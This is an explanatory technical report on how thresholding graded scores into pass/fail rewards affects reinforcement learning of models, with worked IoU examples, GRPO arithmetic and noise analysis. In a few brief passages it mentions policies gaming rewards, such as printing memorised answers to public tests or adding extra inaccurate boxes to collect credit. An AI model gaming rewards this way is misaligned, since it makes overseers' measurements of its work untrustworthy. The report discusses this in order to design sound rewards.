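# Boundary effects of turning graded outcomes into pass or fail rewards

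## How a graded outcome becomes a pass or fail reward

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and a training rule adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many tasks have graded scores. A predicted box around an object in a photograph may overlap the true box slightly or almost perfectly, a computer program may pass some of its tests and fail others, and a numeric answer may be off by one per cent or by a factor of ten. Designers often convert these scores to pass or fail by choosing a threshold and giving a reward of 1 to every attempt that reaches it and 0 to the rest. This changes what the system learns, most visibly from attempts close to the threshold.

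### Scores, cutoffs and rewards

The *graded score*, s, is the measure of an outcome before anyone applies a cutoff to it. The *cutoff*, c, is the value that s must reach to count as a pass; papers often say "threshold" or "tolerance". The *pass/fail reward* is then

R = 1 if s ≥ c, and R = 0 if s < c.

Where smaller is better, as with errors and distances, the same rule works with the sign of s reversed. The usual cases are these:

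- Finding an object in an image: the predicted box passes if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and it runs from 0 to 1.
- Writing a program: the program passes if it passes every test.
- Giving a number: the answer passes if it lies within a relative tolerance, say 1%, of the true value.
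- Moving a robot: the episode passes if the robot ends within a set distance of its goal.
- Keeping an output short: the text passes if it stays under a length limit.

*MedLoc-R1* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that locate lesions in medical images, gives the box rule in exactly this form. For programs, *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the graded score as the *test pass rate*, the share of a program's tests that it passes. With 20 tests, the score can take 21 values. The usual reward amounts to a cutoff of 1.0, so it separates only the top value from the other 20.

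Some training runs add up rewards from several cutoffs. *Seg-Zero* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to locate the object that a written query describes. The model earned one point for an IoU above 0.5, one for a box within 10 pixels of the true one, and one for marker points within 100 pixels of the true ones, plus points for correct formatting. The total can take several values, but it still jumps by a full point at each cutoff.

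The *policy* is the system in training, treated as a probability distribution over what it will do, and an *attempt* (many papers say "rollout") is one sample from that distribution. The *pass probability*, p, is the chance that an attempt by the current policy reaches the cutoff. Because R is always 1 or 0, the average reward equals p, so training on R alone rewards an increase in s only when that also raises p. *Partial credit* means a reward above zero for an outcome short of the full pass. Evaluators of code models also use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes.

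### A box that slides sideways

Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the model predicts a box of the right size that sits d pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share an area of (100 − d) × 100 and together cover (100 + d) × 100, so

IoU = (100 − d) / (100 + d).

At d = 33 the IoU is 67/133, or 0.504, and the box passes a cutoff of 0.5. At d = 34 the IoU is 66/134, or 0.493, and the box fails. That one-pixel shift lowers the IoU by about 0.011 and the reward by 1. The reward is constant on either side of it. It stays the same when d falls from 90 to 34, although the IoU rises from 0.05 to 0.49, and when d falls from 33 to 0, a perfect fit, although the IoU roughly doubles.

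A *near-miss*, such as the box at 34 pixels, falls just short of the cutoff and gets the same reward as a total failure. The box at 33 pixels is a *bare pass*, an outcome just past the cutoff that gets the same reward as an excellent one. Designers of vision systems object to both. *EviRover* (2026), which trains a model to find differences between images, rejects the benchmark's cutoff as a reward because boxes that overlap a real difference but miss the cutoff would earn zero. It also rejects a very low cutoff, because a loose box with an IoU of 0.1 would earn as much as a tight one with 0.9. *UI-AGILE* (2025), on models that operate software by clicking on the screen, objects that a pass/fail reward gives a click on the edge of a button the same score as one at its centre, and so teaches the model where the button's boundary is instead of its middle.

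That last objection is a little too strong, because a policy does not place its click, or its box, in exactly the same spot every time. When its attempts scatter, aiming nearer the middle makes fewer of them miss, which raises p. The incentive to aim for the centre therefore comes entirely from the attempts that would otherwise miss, and it weakens as misses become rare.

A fixed cutoff also allows less error, in pixels, on smaller objects. A cutoff of 0.5 allows a sideways shift of up to one third of the box's width, which is only 5 pixels for a lesion 15 pixels wide. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed cutoff of 0.5 works well on everyday photographs but is hard to reach on medical images, where the targets are small and their borders blurred.

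### From reward to update

A *policy gradient* is a training rule that makes an attempt more likely when its reward is above a baseline and less likely when it is below, in proportion to the difference. For each attempt y, the rule computes the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make y more probable, usually written ∇log π(y), and multiplies it by R − b, where R is the reward and b is the baseline. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that under a pass/fail reward, the average of these updates is exactly the gradient of the pass probability for any baseline that does not depend on the attempt.

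Much recent work on language models takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. The method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper. The model makes, say, eight attempts at one task. Each attempt then receives a *group-normalised advantage*,

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Comparing attempts at the same task cancels out the difficulty of the task, as Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains, and it spares the designer a second network that would have to predict how hard each task is. GRPO also limits how far a single step can move the policy, but those limits do not affect the argument here.

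Here are eight attempts at the sliding box. The last column shows the advantages they would receive if the reward were the IoU itself.

| Shift d (pixels) | IoU | Pass/fail reward | Advantage from pass/fail reward | Advantage from IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.905 | 1 | +1.73 | +2.11 |
| 33 | 0.504 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.46 |
| 34 | 0.493 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.41 |
| 40 | 0.429 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.15 |
| 50 | 0.333 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.24 |
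| 60 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.59 |
| 70 | 0.176 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.89 |
| 90 | 0.053 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.40 |

With the cutoff, the update pushes the policy equally hard towards the boxes that miss by 5 and 33 pixels, and equally hard away from the boxes that miss by 34 and 90. Without the cutoff, it pushes the policy mildly and almost equally towards the 33-pixel and 34-pixel boxes, and most of the push is towards the 5-pixel box.

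Dividing by σ also favours questions on which nearly all attempts agree, according to the textbook. If only one of the eight attempts passes, σ is small and that pass gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas if four pass, each gets +1.

If all eight boxes miss by 34 pixels or more, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every R − μ is 0. If all eight land within 33 pixels, every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so every R − μ is again 0. Either way, the result is a *unanimous group*, which gives no learning signal. Bay and Yearick derive the general rule that when k of G attempts pass, the GRPO update equals the difference between the average direction of the passing attempts and that of the failing ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four attempts pass, 0.33 when one or seven do, and 0 when none or all do.

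Unanimous groups are common. If attempts are independent, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which for G = 8 is under 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Applying this formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) counted unanimous groups in a single training run and found that they made up 69.25% of 800 groups (54.75% all-fail and 14.50% all-pass).

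These two figures describe pass/fail rewards in general, and they do not measure how much information is lost when a cutoff replaces a graded score. A maths answer that is simply right or wrong has no graded score to lose, but the box task does have one. GRPO could still compare eight failing boxes at eight different distances if the cutoff did not give them all a reward of zero.

A run with a high share of unanimous groups can still learn from the groups that are split. Verma describes a run on hard competition maths that showed zero reward on 70% of its steps. It looked so unpromising that his team wrote the order to stop it, but it turned out to be learning steadily from the split groups. In another run he describes, the reward was exactly zero for 156 steps because the task was beyond the model and no attempt ever passed. Unanimous groups used up computing time in both runs, but only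 the first run had split groups to learn from.

### Why practitioners use cutoffs

Some tasks already have a pass mark. In the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, each problem is divided into subtasks. Hugging Face's *Open R1* notes that a submission solves a subtask only if it passes all of that subtask's tests within strict time limits, though solving some of the subtasks still earns a partial score for the problem. Similarly, a click on the edge of a button usually presses it, so bare passes may be less of a problem in that setting than *UI-AGILE* suggests.

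Benchmarks also report how often results reach a cutoff. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) gives the share of predicted boxes that reach an IoU of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, along with the mean IoU. A team that expects to be judged on the share at 0.5 has a reason to reward reaching that cutoff directly. In practice, though, the reward doesn't always match the reported metric. The same paper uses the IoU itself as the training reward, with a small bonus for correct formatting, and Liu and colleagues trained on cutoffs but reported average IoU.

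Another reason to use a cutoff is the worry that a policy will collect partial credit without doing the task. Together AI rewarded its coding model DeepCoder only for programs that passed all their tests, using the 15 hardest when a problem had many, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that this rule was meant to stop tricks such as printing memorised answers to the public tests. How far this worry justifies a cutoff depends on how easily the graded score can be cheated. Verma argues that IoU is hard to cheat, since the only way to raise a box's overlap with the true box is to locate the object better. Cutoffs can also be exploited. *EviRover* notes that when a model may draw as many boxes as it likes, giving full credit for any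 box above a low threshold encourages it to add extra, inaccurate ones.

An older reason for using a pass or fail reward is that raw differences in score can be too small to learn from. *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained an agent to find an object by moving and resizing a box step by step. For each move, the agent received only the sign of the change in IoU, +1 or −1, because the changes were too small to separate good moves clearly from bad ones. When the agent declared that it had found the object, it received +3 if the IoU reached the cutoff and −3 if it did not. This argument is weaker for current systems because GRPO rescales rewards when it divides by σ. Cutoffs can still do better in a direct test, though. In *Seg-Zero*, they beat graded versions of the same rewards by 3.4 points on one test set and trailed by 0.3 on the other.

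### What the evidence has to settle

The sliding box arithmetic leaves four questions unanswered, and we need analysis and experiments to find out how much each one matters in a real training run.

In principle, a pass or fail reward removes every distinction between a near miss and a hopeless attempt. On hard tasks, every attempt in a group can fail, which leaves the policy no differences in reward to learn from within that group. But if the policy passes now and then, those passes may be enough to learn from, and a graded score that misjudges which failures are close to success could be worse than no guidance.

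With a pass cutoff of 0.5 IoU, a policy that reliably shifts its boxes by 20 pixels has an IoU of 0.67 and a pass probability near 1, so more accurate boxes would barely increase its reward. Whether trained policies actually settle there has to be checked by observation.

*Measurement noise* is error in the recorded score that does not reflect the quality of the attempt, and near the bar it can change a pass to a fail or a fail to a pass. If an annotator draws the true box one pixel out of place, a 33-pixel shift can register as 34, and an error of 0.011 in the score becomes an error of 1 in the reward. Imprecise annotations are common. Liu and colleagues checked 100 samples from a widely used family of image datasets and judged the edges imprecise in almost 70% of them.

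The choice of cutoff affects what the policy learns. For the 100-pixel box, shifts of up to 53 pixels pass at a cutoff of 0.3, up to 17 at 0.7, and only up to 5 at 0.9. Moving the cutoff changes which attempts count as near-misses, how often all attempts in a group get the same reward, and how much room for improvement is left once nearly every attempt passes.

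## Mathematical analysis: what a cutoff rewards

### One slice of the score distribution

Suppose someone picks a cutoff at random between 0 and 1 and applies it to a box with an IoU of 0.504. The box passes if the cutoff falls at or below 0.504, so it passes with probability 0.504. The same holds for any score between 0 and 1: averaged over all possible cutoffs, the pass/fail reward equals the score. Taking the mean over a policy's attempts gives

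E[s] = ∫₀¹ P(s ≥ c) dc.

The mean score equals the pass probability averaged over all cutoffs. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this identity in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

The eight sliding boxes of the previous section have a mean IoU of 0.393. At cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the shares that pass are 0.875, 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. These shares average 0.40, so averaging the pass rates at just five evenly spaced cutoffs nearly recovers the mean IoU.

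The identity also holds for gradients. Training on the raw score optimizes the pass probabilities at all cutoffs with equal weight, while training on a pass/fail reward optimizes only the one at its chosen cutoff. If the worst of the eight boxes improves from a 90-pixel shift to a 40-pixel shift, the pass shares rise at cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.3 but not at 0.5, so a policy trained with a cutoff of 0.5 gets no extra reward for the improvement.

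A reward based on a single cutoff also ignores how far a passing attempt exceeds it. Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that the resulting policy can do well at the chosen cutoff but remain poor at higher ones. They don't treat the mean score as the ideal alternative either, because two policies with the same mean can differ greatly in how often they produce an excellent attempt.

A cutoff discards more information when more attempts score strictly between 0 and 1. If every program passes either all its tests or none, the pass probability is the same at every cutoff above 0, so any one of these cutoffs preserves all the information in the score. If a box detector's IoUs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pass probability falls steadily as the cutoff rises, and a single cutoff discards much of the information.

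### Bell-shaped scores and a fixed cutoff

To see how the learning signal depends on the distance to the bar, assume that a policy's scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. (In the GRPO formula σ was the spread of rewards within a group. From here on it is the spread of the scores.) Let

z = (m − c) / σ,

the distance from the cutoff to the mean, counted in spreads. It is negative when the typical attempt fails. The pass probability is then

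p = Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Writing φ(z) for the height of that curve at z, the two slopes are

∂p/∂m = φ(z)/σ and ∂p/∂σ = −zφ(z)/σ.

The slope in m measures how much the policy gains when every score rises slightly. It equals the density of attempts at the cutoff, because only attempts close to the cutoff can switch between pass and fail when all the scores move a little. This holds for any distribution that shifts as a whole, bell-shaped or not. The table gives the slope as a fraction of its peak, along with the chance that a group of eight attempts all pass or all fail.

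| z | Pass probability | Slope in m, relative to peak | Chance that eight attempts are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 99% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.61 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.61 | 25% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.011 | 99% |

If a box policy's IoU has a spread of 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.5, raising the mean IoU by 0.01 adds 0.12 percentage points to the pass rate from a starting mean of 0.35, 7.9 points from 0.50, and 0.07 points from 0.65. With the raw IoU as the reward, the gain would be 0.01 in all three cases.

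The signal fades equally on both sides of the cutoff. A policy at z = −3 does badly and has almost nothing to learn from. A policy at z = 3 also stops improving, but it already passes nearly always, so this matters only if someone needs more than a pass.

GRPO partly offsets this fading by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a pass/fail reward. In a very large group, this would raise the slope at z = ±3 from 1.1% to 15% of its value at z = 0. With groups of eight, the slope averaged over all groups reaches only about 1.6%, because at that distance nearly every group contains all passes or all fails.

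*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) derives the same collapse at both ends for a different task, training a language model to stop producing forbidden items, where an answer passes if it contains none. The paper compares this pass or fail reward with one that falls smoothly as the number of forbidden items rises, and shows that the smooth reward keeps some variance as long as that number varies between answers. This helps mostly at the start of training. Once nearly every answer contains zero forbidden items, the number hardly varies, so the smooth reward varies little too. IoU is different because boxes well past the cutoff can still be better or worse.

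A policy that scores far below the cutoff but occasionally passes learns in rare, large steps. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes training with a pass/fail reward as mostly no signal, followed by an outsized jump. Training is unstable when p is small because the variance of the updates, relative to the square of the average update, grows roughly as 1/p. The paper instead blames an extremely high variance, but its own theorem makes the variance proportional to p, so it shrinks as passes become rare. The paper also notes an extreme case, in which a policy that gives a wrong answer with full confidence receives zero reward every time and so has no gradient to change it. In the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a mean below the cutoff and a spread close to zero.

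Consistent with this analysis, Verma recommends a pass/fail reward when the model already succeeds sometimes, and a graded one when every attempt starts at zero or a program can measure the distance to the goal, provided that the designer guards the graded score against gaming. He also advises testing a reward on hand-built good, bad and near-miss examples before training, because a bug in the reward looks exactly like a failure to learn. The two would be especially hard to tell apart at z = −3, where a correct scorer would produce almost the same training curve as a broken one that always returned 0.

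### Gambling below the bar and caution above it

Increasing σ raises the pass probability when the mean is below the cutoff, where z is negative, and lowers it when the mean is above the cutoff. If the reward is the raw score, σ has no effect on the expected reward, which depends only on the mean.

Suppose two policies have normally distributed scores with the same mean, 0.7, but one has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other 0.2. Their average rewards are equal if the reward is the score itself, but not if it depends on passing a cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.8, the steadier policy passes 2.3% of the time and the more erratic one 30.9%. At a cutoff of 0.6, the steadier policy passes more often, 97.7% of the time compared with 69.1%.

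The effect is strong enough to give a policy with a lower mean the higher pass rate. At the cutoff of 0.8, a policy with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2 passes 15.9% of the time, about seven times as often as the steady policy with a mean of 0.7. At the cutoff of 0.6, the steady policy passes more often than one with a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2, which passes 84.1% of the time. Dividing the slope of the pass rate with respect to spread by its slope with respect to the mean gives −z. For a policy two spreads below the cutoff, a small increase in spread therefore raises the pass rate twice as much as an equal increase in the mean.

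Sometimes the designer wants this behaviour. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) notes that scientists run a given series of experiments only once, usually to push some measure past a threshold, so it scores an experimental strategy by the share of simulated runs that meet the threshold. It also says that the literature on experimental design has largely ignored this kind of risk. A laboratory that needs a material to reach a certain strength may reasonably prefer the erratic strategy when the steady one would almost certainly fall short.

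Spread is more useful when a user can make repeated attempts. If they can make eight attempts and a reliable checker picks out any that pass, then with a cutoff of 0.8 the steady policy produces at least one pass 17% of the time and the erratic policy 95%. If the user gets only one attempt, has no checker, and gets some value from a score of 0.75, the steady policy may be better.

In tasks with several steps, the right amount of risk also depends on the reward collected so far. *R2L* (2025) studies how to maximise the probability that the total reward exceeds a threshold, and gives the policy the reward it still has to collect as an extra input. Suppose an agent needs 10 points, has one move left, and can choose between a sure 3 points and a 20% chance of 8. If it already has 8 points, it should take the sure 3. If it has only 3, the sure option guarantees failure, so it should gamble, even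 though the gamble is worth only 1.6 points on average. The agent can tell these cases apart only if it can see its running total.

How far trained policies follow these incentives depends on whether they can change their spread. A robot with a fixed amount of motor error can't change its spread much, but a language model has more flexibility because training can concentrate its probability on one approach or distribute it across several. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* argues, from the high relative variance of the updates, that maximising a pass/fail reward forces the policy to stay sufficiently random. That fits the bell-curve model when passes are rare, but when the average outcome is above the bar, the model predicts pressure to reduce randomness.

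### How much information a pass or fail carries

A cutoff also makes it harder to tell whether one version of a policy is better than another. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which says how precisely a reading pins down an unknown quantity; doubling the information halves the variance of the best estimate. One raw score carries 1/σ² about the mean m. One pass/fail reading carries the square of the slope ∂p/∂m divided by the variance p(1 − p). The ratio of the second to the first is

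φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))).

| Distance of the mean from the cutoff, in spreads | Share of the information kept | Pass/fail readings that match one raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 69 |

The loss is modest for a policy at the bar, which passes half the time. It would need about 60% more attempts to make up for the loss, and that may be feasible. A policy three spreads from the bar would need too many extra attempts to be practical.

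Psychologists and medical researchers used the same formula long before language models, because they often split patients or test subjects into "high" and "low" groups. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that splitting one of two normally distributed measures into two groups multiplies their correlation by φ(z)/√(p(1 − p)). The square of that multiplier is the share of explained variance that remains, which is 0.637 for a split at the mean, 0.581 at half a standard deviation away, 0.439 at one and 0.269 at one and a half.

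Cohen also expressed the loss in terms of discarded cases. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 subjects, a researcher has a 78% chance of detecting the correlation from the original scores and a 57% chance after splitting one measure at its mean. The original scores would give the same 57% chance with only 50 subjects, so the split is equivalent to discarding 30 of the 80. A split one standard deviation from the mean is equivalent to discarding about 55% of the cases.

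Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, give a similar figure for medicine. Splitting at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. In one model of the course of a liver disease, keeping a blood measure continuous explained 31% more of the variability than splitting it at the median. They also object that a split treats patients just either side of the line as very different when they are very similar, which is the near-miss problem in a clinical setting. They add that the loss can be quite small with four or five categories instead of two.

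These papers are about researchers estimating a relationship, which is slightly different from what a policy gradient does. Each policy gradient update multiplies the reward, minus its baseline, by a direction in parameter space. The ratio in the table still applies if most of the variation between these directions is unrelated to the score, which is likely for large models. The noise from this variation grows with the variance of the reward, which is σ² for the raw score and p(1 − p) for pass/fail. The useful part of the update grows with the slope in m, which is 1 for the raw score and φ(z)/σ for pass/fail. Squaring the useful part and dividing by the noise gives the same ratio.

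The condition matters because, in a toy policy whose only parameter is m, the comparison reverses close to the bar. At z = 0, with a baseline equal to the mean reward in each case, the squared signal of a single update is 1.75 times its variance with the pass/fail reward but only 0.5 times with the raw score. The raw score gives noisier updates here because an attempt far from the mean has both an extreme reward and a large log-probability gradient, and the update multiplies the two. A cutoff reduces this noise by capping the reward. When m is more than about 0.7 spreads from the bar, the raw score is again less noisy.

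Cohen rejects some researchers' argument that a scale can be too crude to deserve fine distinctions, because splitting it adds a new error to whatever error it already had. But *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, a study of a clinical rating of patients' response to lithium, found another case where splitting helps, using simulated data. When the rating was less reliable at one end than at the other, a split away from the middle kept more statistical power than the continuous rating did. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) shows that for a noisy learned score with two true quality levels, a well-placed cutoff keeps most of the ability to tell good from bad.

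Cohen allows another exception, for relationships shaped like a step, but calls them uncommon in the behavioural sciences. They are more common in programming contests, where a submission that fails one test of a subtask earns no points for that subtask. If an outcome's value changes only at the cutoff, the pass/fail reward measures that value exactly. The differences it ignores may still help the policy learn by showing which failures are close to passing.

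### When a cutoff points at the wrong action

Russo (2026) shows in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a cutoff can be a stronger version of the raw score, as well as the weaker version this analysis has considered so far, and works out when the cutoff becomes misleading.

*Success conditioning* means collecting attempts, keeping the ones that passed, and training the policy to imitate them. It is also known by other names, such as rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning. Russo proves that the first imitation step points in the direction of the policy gradient of the pass probability p, with its length scaled by 1/p. The two methods diverge only if imitation continues on the same attempts instead of drawing new ones.

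By Bayes' rule, imitating only the attempts that pass multiplies the probability of each action by its pass probability and divides by the overall pass probability. An action that passes twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. The gain therefore depends on how much pass probabilities differ between actions. Russo measures this with *action-influence*, the square of the ratio between the standard deviation of the pass probability across actions and its mean. For a task with a single decision, the relative improvement in the success rate equals the action-influence. If two actions are chosen equally often and pass 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

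To judge a cutoff, Russo compares it with a "faithful" pass/fail reward whose average equals the raw score, which random labels can supply. The improvement in the true score from using the cutoff, divided by the improvement from using the faithful reward, is the product of two factors:

- *discrimination*, the relative spread of pass probabilities across actions under the cutoff, divided by the relative spread of their mean scores;
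- *alignment*, the correlation across actions between the pass probability and the mean score.

A cutoff helps when it separates the actions more sharply than their mean scores do and ranks them in roughly the same order. If it tends to reverse that order, separating them more sharply makes things worse.

Russo illustrates this with 100 actions, called arms. One arm gives an average reward of 0.9, with rewards clustered around that value. The other 99 each give an average reward of 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and 1, more so in some arms than in others. The starting policy picks an arm at random, for an average reward of 0.504. The table shows the result of one round of imitation, calculated from the reward distributions Russo specifies and averaged over the possible distributions for the 99 arms.

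| Reward | Special arm passes | Ordinary arm passes | New chance of choosing the special arm | New mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Cutoff 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Cutoff 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Cutoff 0.9 | 58% | 21% | 2.7% | 0.511 |
| Cutoff 0.95 | 25% | 15% | 1.6% | 0.507 |
| Cutoff 0.98 | 5% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.502 |

A cutoff of 0.8 improves the mean score about 2.6 times as much as the faithful reward does. The special arm clears 0.8 nearly every time and the others mostly don't, so the cutoff separates them better than their mean scores of 0.9 and 0.5 do. Discrimination is 2.9 times that of the faithful reward, and alignment is 0.90.

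At a cutoff of 0.98, discrimination rises further, to 4.8 times, but alignment falls to −0.11. The special arm rarely returns 0.98 or more, whereas the most variable ordinary arms do so about 17% of the time. Imitating the passes therefore shifts the policy towards those arms and makes it worse. Imitation switches from improving the policy to worsening it at a cutoff of about 0.97.

All these changes are small in absolute terms because one round of imitation moves the policy only a little. Repeating the process with fresh attempts would magnify them. At a cutoff of 0.8, the policy would eventually settle on the special arm, while at 0.98 it would settle on the most erratic arm and earn 0.5.

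Russo traces this kind of failure to earlier work on "counting on luck". *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) examined systems that learn from recorded episodes by imitating those that achieved a desired total reward. In its example, one of three actions always pays 1 and the other two are gambles. Among the recorded episodes that paid exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. The gamble's failures never enter the training set, so it looks as good as the safe action. A policy that imitates those episodes therefore averages −0.17, however many episodes it has seen, when it could have earned 1 every time.

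Paster and colleagues also tested the problem on games where the best achievable average was 1.0. Systems that imitated high-reward episodes reached −0.02 on the gambling task, 0.80 on Connect Four against an opponent with random elements, and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. Their own method groups episodes so that luck does not affect the grouping, then imitates according to the group's average reward. It reached 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, respectively. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly separates what the policy's actions determine from what the environment does at random.

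The failure in the gambling example comes partly from imitating old data rather than from the cutoff. The safe action returns 1 every time and the gamble only half the time, so training on fresh attempts with a reward for getting exactly 1 would gradually eliminate the gamble. The 100 arms are a harder case because the erratic arms actually do pass a cutoff of 0.98 more often, so more data and training would make the problem worse.

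There is less room for this kind of luck in text generation. When a language model writes an answer, each word it chooses goes straight into the text, and no outside chance affects the result before scoring. A choice can still be risky, such as an opening step that could lead to a brilliant solution or to nonsense. But the outcome then depends on the model's later choices, which training can also improve.

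### What the models assume

The bell curve is only a convenient approximation, since IoU and the fraction of tests passed can't exceed 1. With this curve, the erratic policy with a mean of 0.7 and a spread of 0.2 would score above 1 on 6.7% of its attempts. This hardly matters in that example, because capping those scores at 1 leaves the pass rates unchanged and lowers the mean only to 0.694. The approximation matters more for programs that tend to pass either all their tests or none, because their scores cluster at the two extremes. A policy that writes such programs can pass half the time and still have few attempts near the cutoff, so a general rise in its scores would barely change its pass rate. Cohen thought that moderate departures from normality would make the correlation that remains after applying a cutoff 1% to 15% higher than his figures.

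The formulas also describe one task at a time, while a training set holds thousands. A pass/fail reward can give almost no signal on any task even when the average pass rate is 50%, which looks ideal, because half the tasks could be at z = 3 and half at z = −3. A policy that fails most tasks can still learn steadily from the few where its outcomes are near the cutoff.

The Gaussian results assume that training can change m and σ independently. In practice, an update changes the model's parameters, which usually changes both m and σ and sometimes changes scores on other tasks. If a policy's mean score is below the cutoff, every update that increases σ may also lower m, or raising m may be the only way to pass at all.

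Russo's equalities are exact, but they assume perfect imitation with unlimited data. He sets aside finite samples, models that can only approximate the target policy, and large-scale optimisation. He also notes that repeated rounds could stall if the policy collapses onto a poor action and stops exploring. The 100-arm example has a single decision and was built to show both effects clearly, so its values of 0.8 and 0.97 don't transfer to other tasks. In a real run, the balance would also shift during training, because steady attempts may later easily reach a cutoff that only erratic ones could reach at the start.

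## Measurement noise near the cutoff

The calculations so far treat the recorded score as exact. In practice it comes from a clock, a set of tests, an annotator or a grading model, and all of these make errors.

### From an error in the score to an error in the reward

Suppose the recorded score is s + ε, where s is the true score and ε is random noise that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02. With a cutoff of 0.8, an attempt passes with probability

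P = Φ((s − 0.8) / 0.02).

If someone scored the same attempt many times, its reward would have a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability that the attempt passes. This is the formula from the previous section, with measurement noise in place of the policy's own spread.

| True score | Chance of passing | Spread of the reward | Spread relative to the noise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
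| 0.70 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0005 | 0.03 times |
| 0.76 | 2.3% | 0.15 | 7.5 times |
| 0.79 | 31% | 0.46 | 23 times |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.50 | 25 times |
| 0.81 | 69% | 0.46 | 23 times |
| 0.84 | 97.7% | 0.15 | 7.5 times |

For an attempt exactly at the bar, noise of 0.02 in the score becomes a spread of 0.5 in the reward, 25 times larger. A more precise instrument would narrow the range of scores where the cutoff magnifies noise, but an attempt at the bar would still be equally likely to pass or fail. In this example, the cutoff magnifies noise for true scores within about 0.067 of the bar and reduces it everywhere else. At a true score of 0.70, the pass/fail reward has almost no noise, while the raw score still has noise of 0.02.

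For two attempts with true scores of 0.79 and 0.81, the pass or fail verdicts give the right order 48% of the time, a tie 43% of the time and the wrong order 10% of the time. The recorded scores give the right order 76% of the time and the wrong order 24% of the time. The cutoff therefore produces fewer reversals than the raw scores but many more ties.

Averaged over the noise, the reward rises smoothly with the true score. An attempt with a true score of 0.81 gets an average reward of 0.69, and one at 0.83 gets 0.93. Near-misses therefore receive partial credit, and attempts that barely pass can still gain reward by improving. This makes errors near the cutoff less harmful than the same number of errors elsewhere. If a policy's true scores have a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.1, the noise makes 6.3% of the verdicts wrong. But it increases the total spread only from 0.1 to 0.102, so the slope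 of the pass rate with respect to the mean score falls by only 2%.

Errors that strike all attempts alike cost more. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, describe the standard model. If a grader wrongly passes a share a of the bad attempts and wrongly fails a share b of the good ones, whatever their content, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

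J = 1 − a − b.

When a and b are both 6.3%, J is 0.87, so the same number of wrong verdicts reduces the signal by 13% instead of 2%.

When passes are rare, noise near the cutoff affects a large share of them. If the policy's mean is 0.6, fewer than 1% of the verdicts are wrong, but false passes make up 22% of all recorded passes, because far more attempts lie just below the cutoff than just above it. These false passes do less harm than their share suggests, because they go to near-misses, which are much better than the policy's typical attempt. The noise also makes the slope in the mean score about 6% steeper.

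### Equal attempts, unequal advantages

If eight attempts all have a true score of exactly 0.8, they are equally good and ideally would produce no update. Under a pass/fail reward, however, all eight get the same result only 0.8% of the time. The most common split is four passes and four fails. In 3% of groups, a single attempt passes by luck and gets +2.65, as any lone pass in eight does, while the other seven get −0.38 each. Lone lucky passes are more common when the true score is slightly below the cutoff. With eight attempts at 0.76, exactly one passes 15% of the time.

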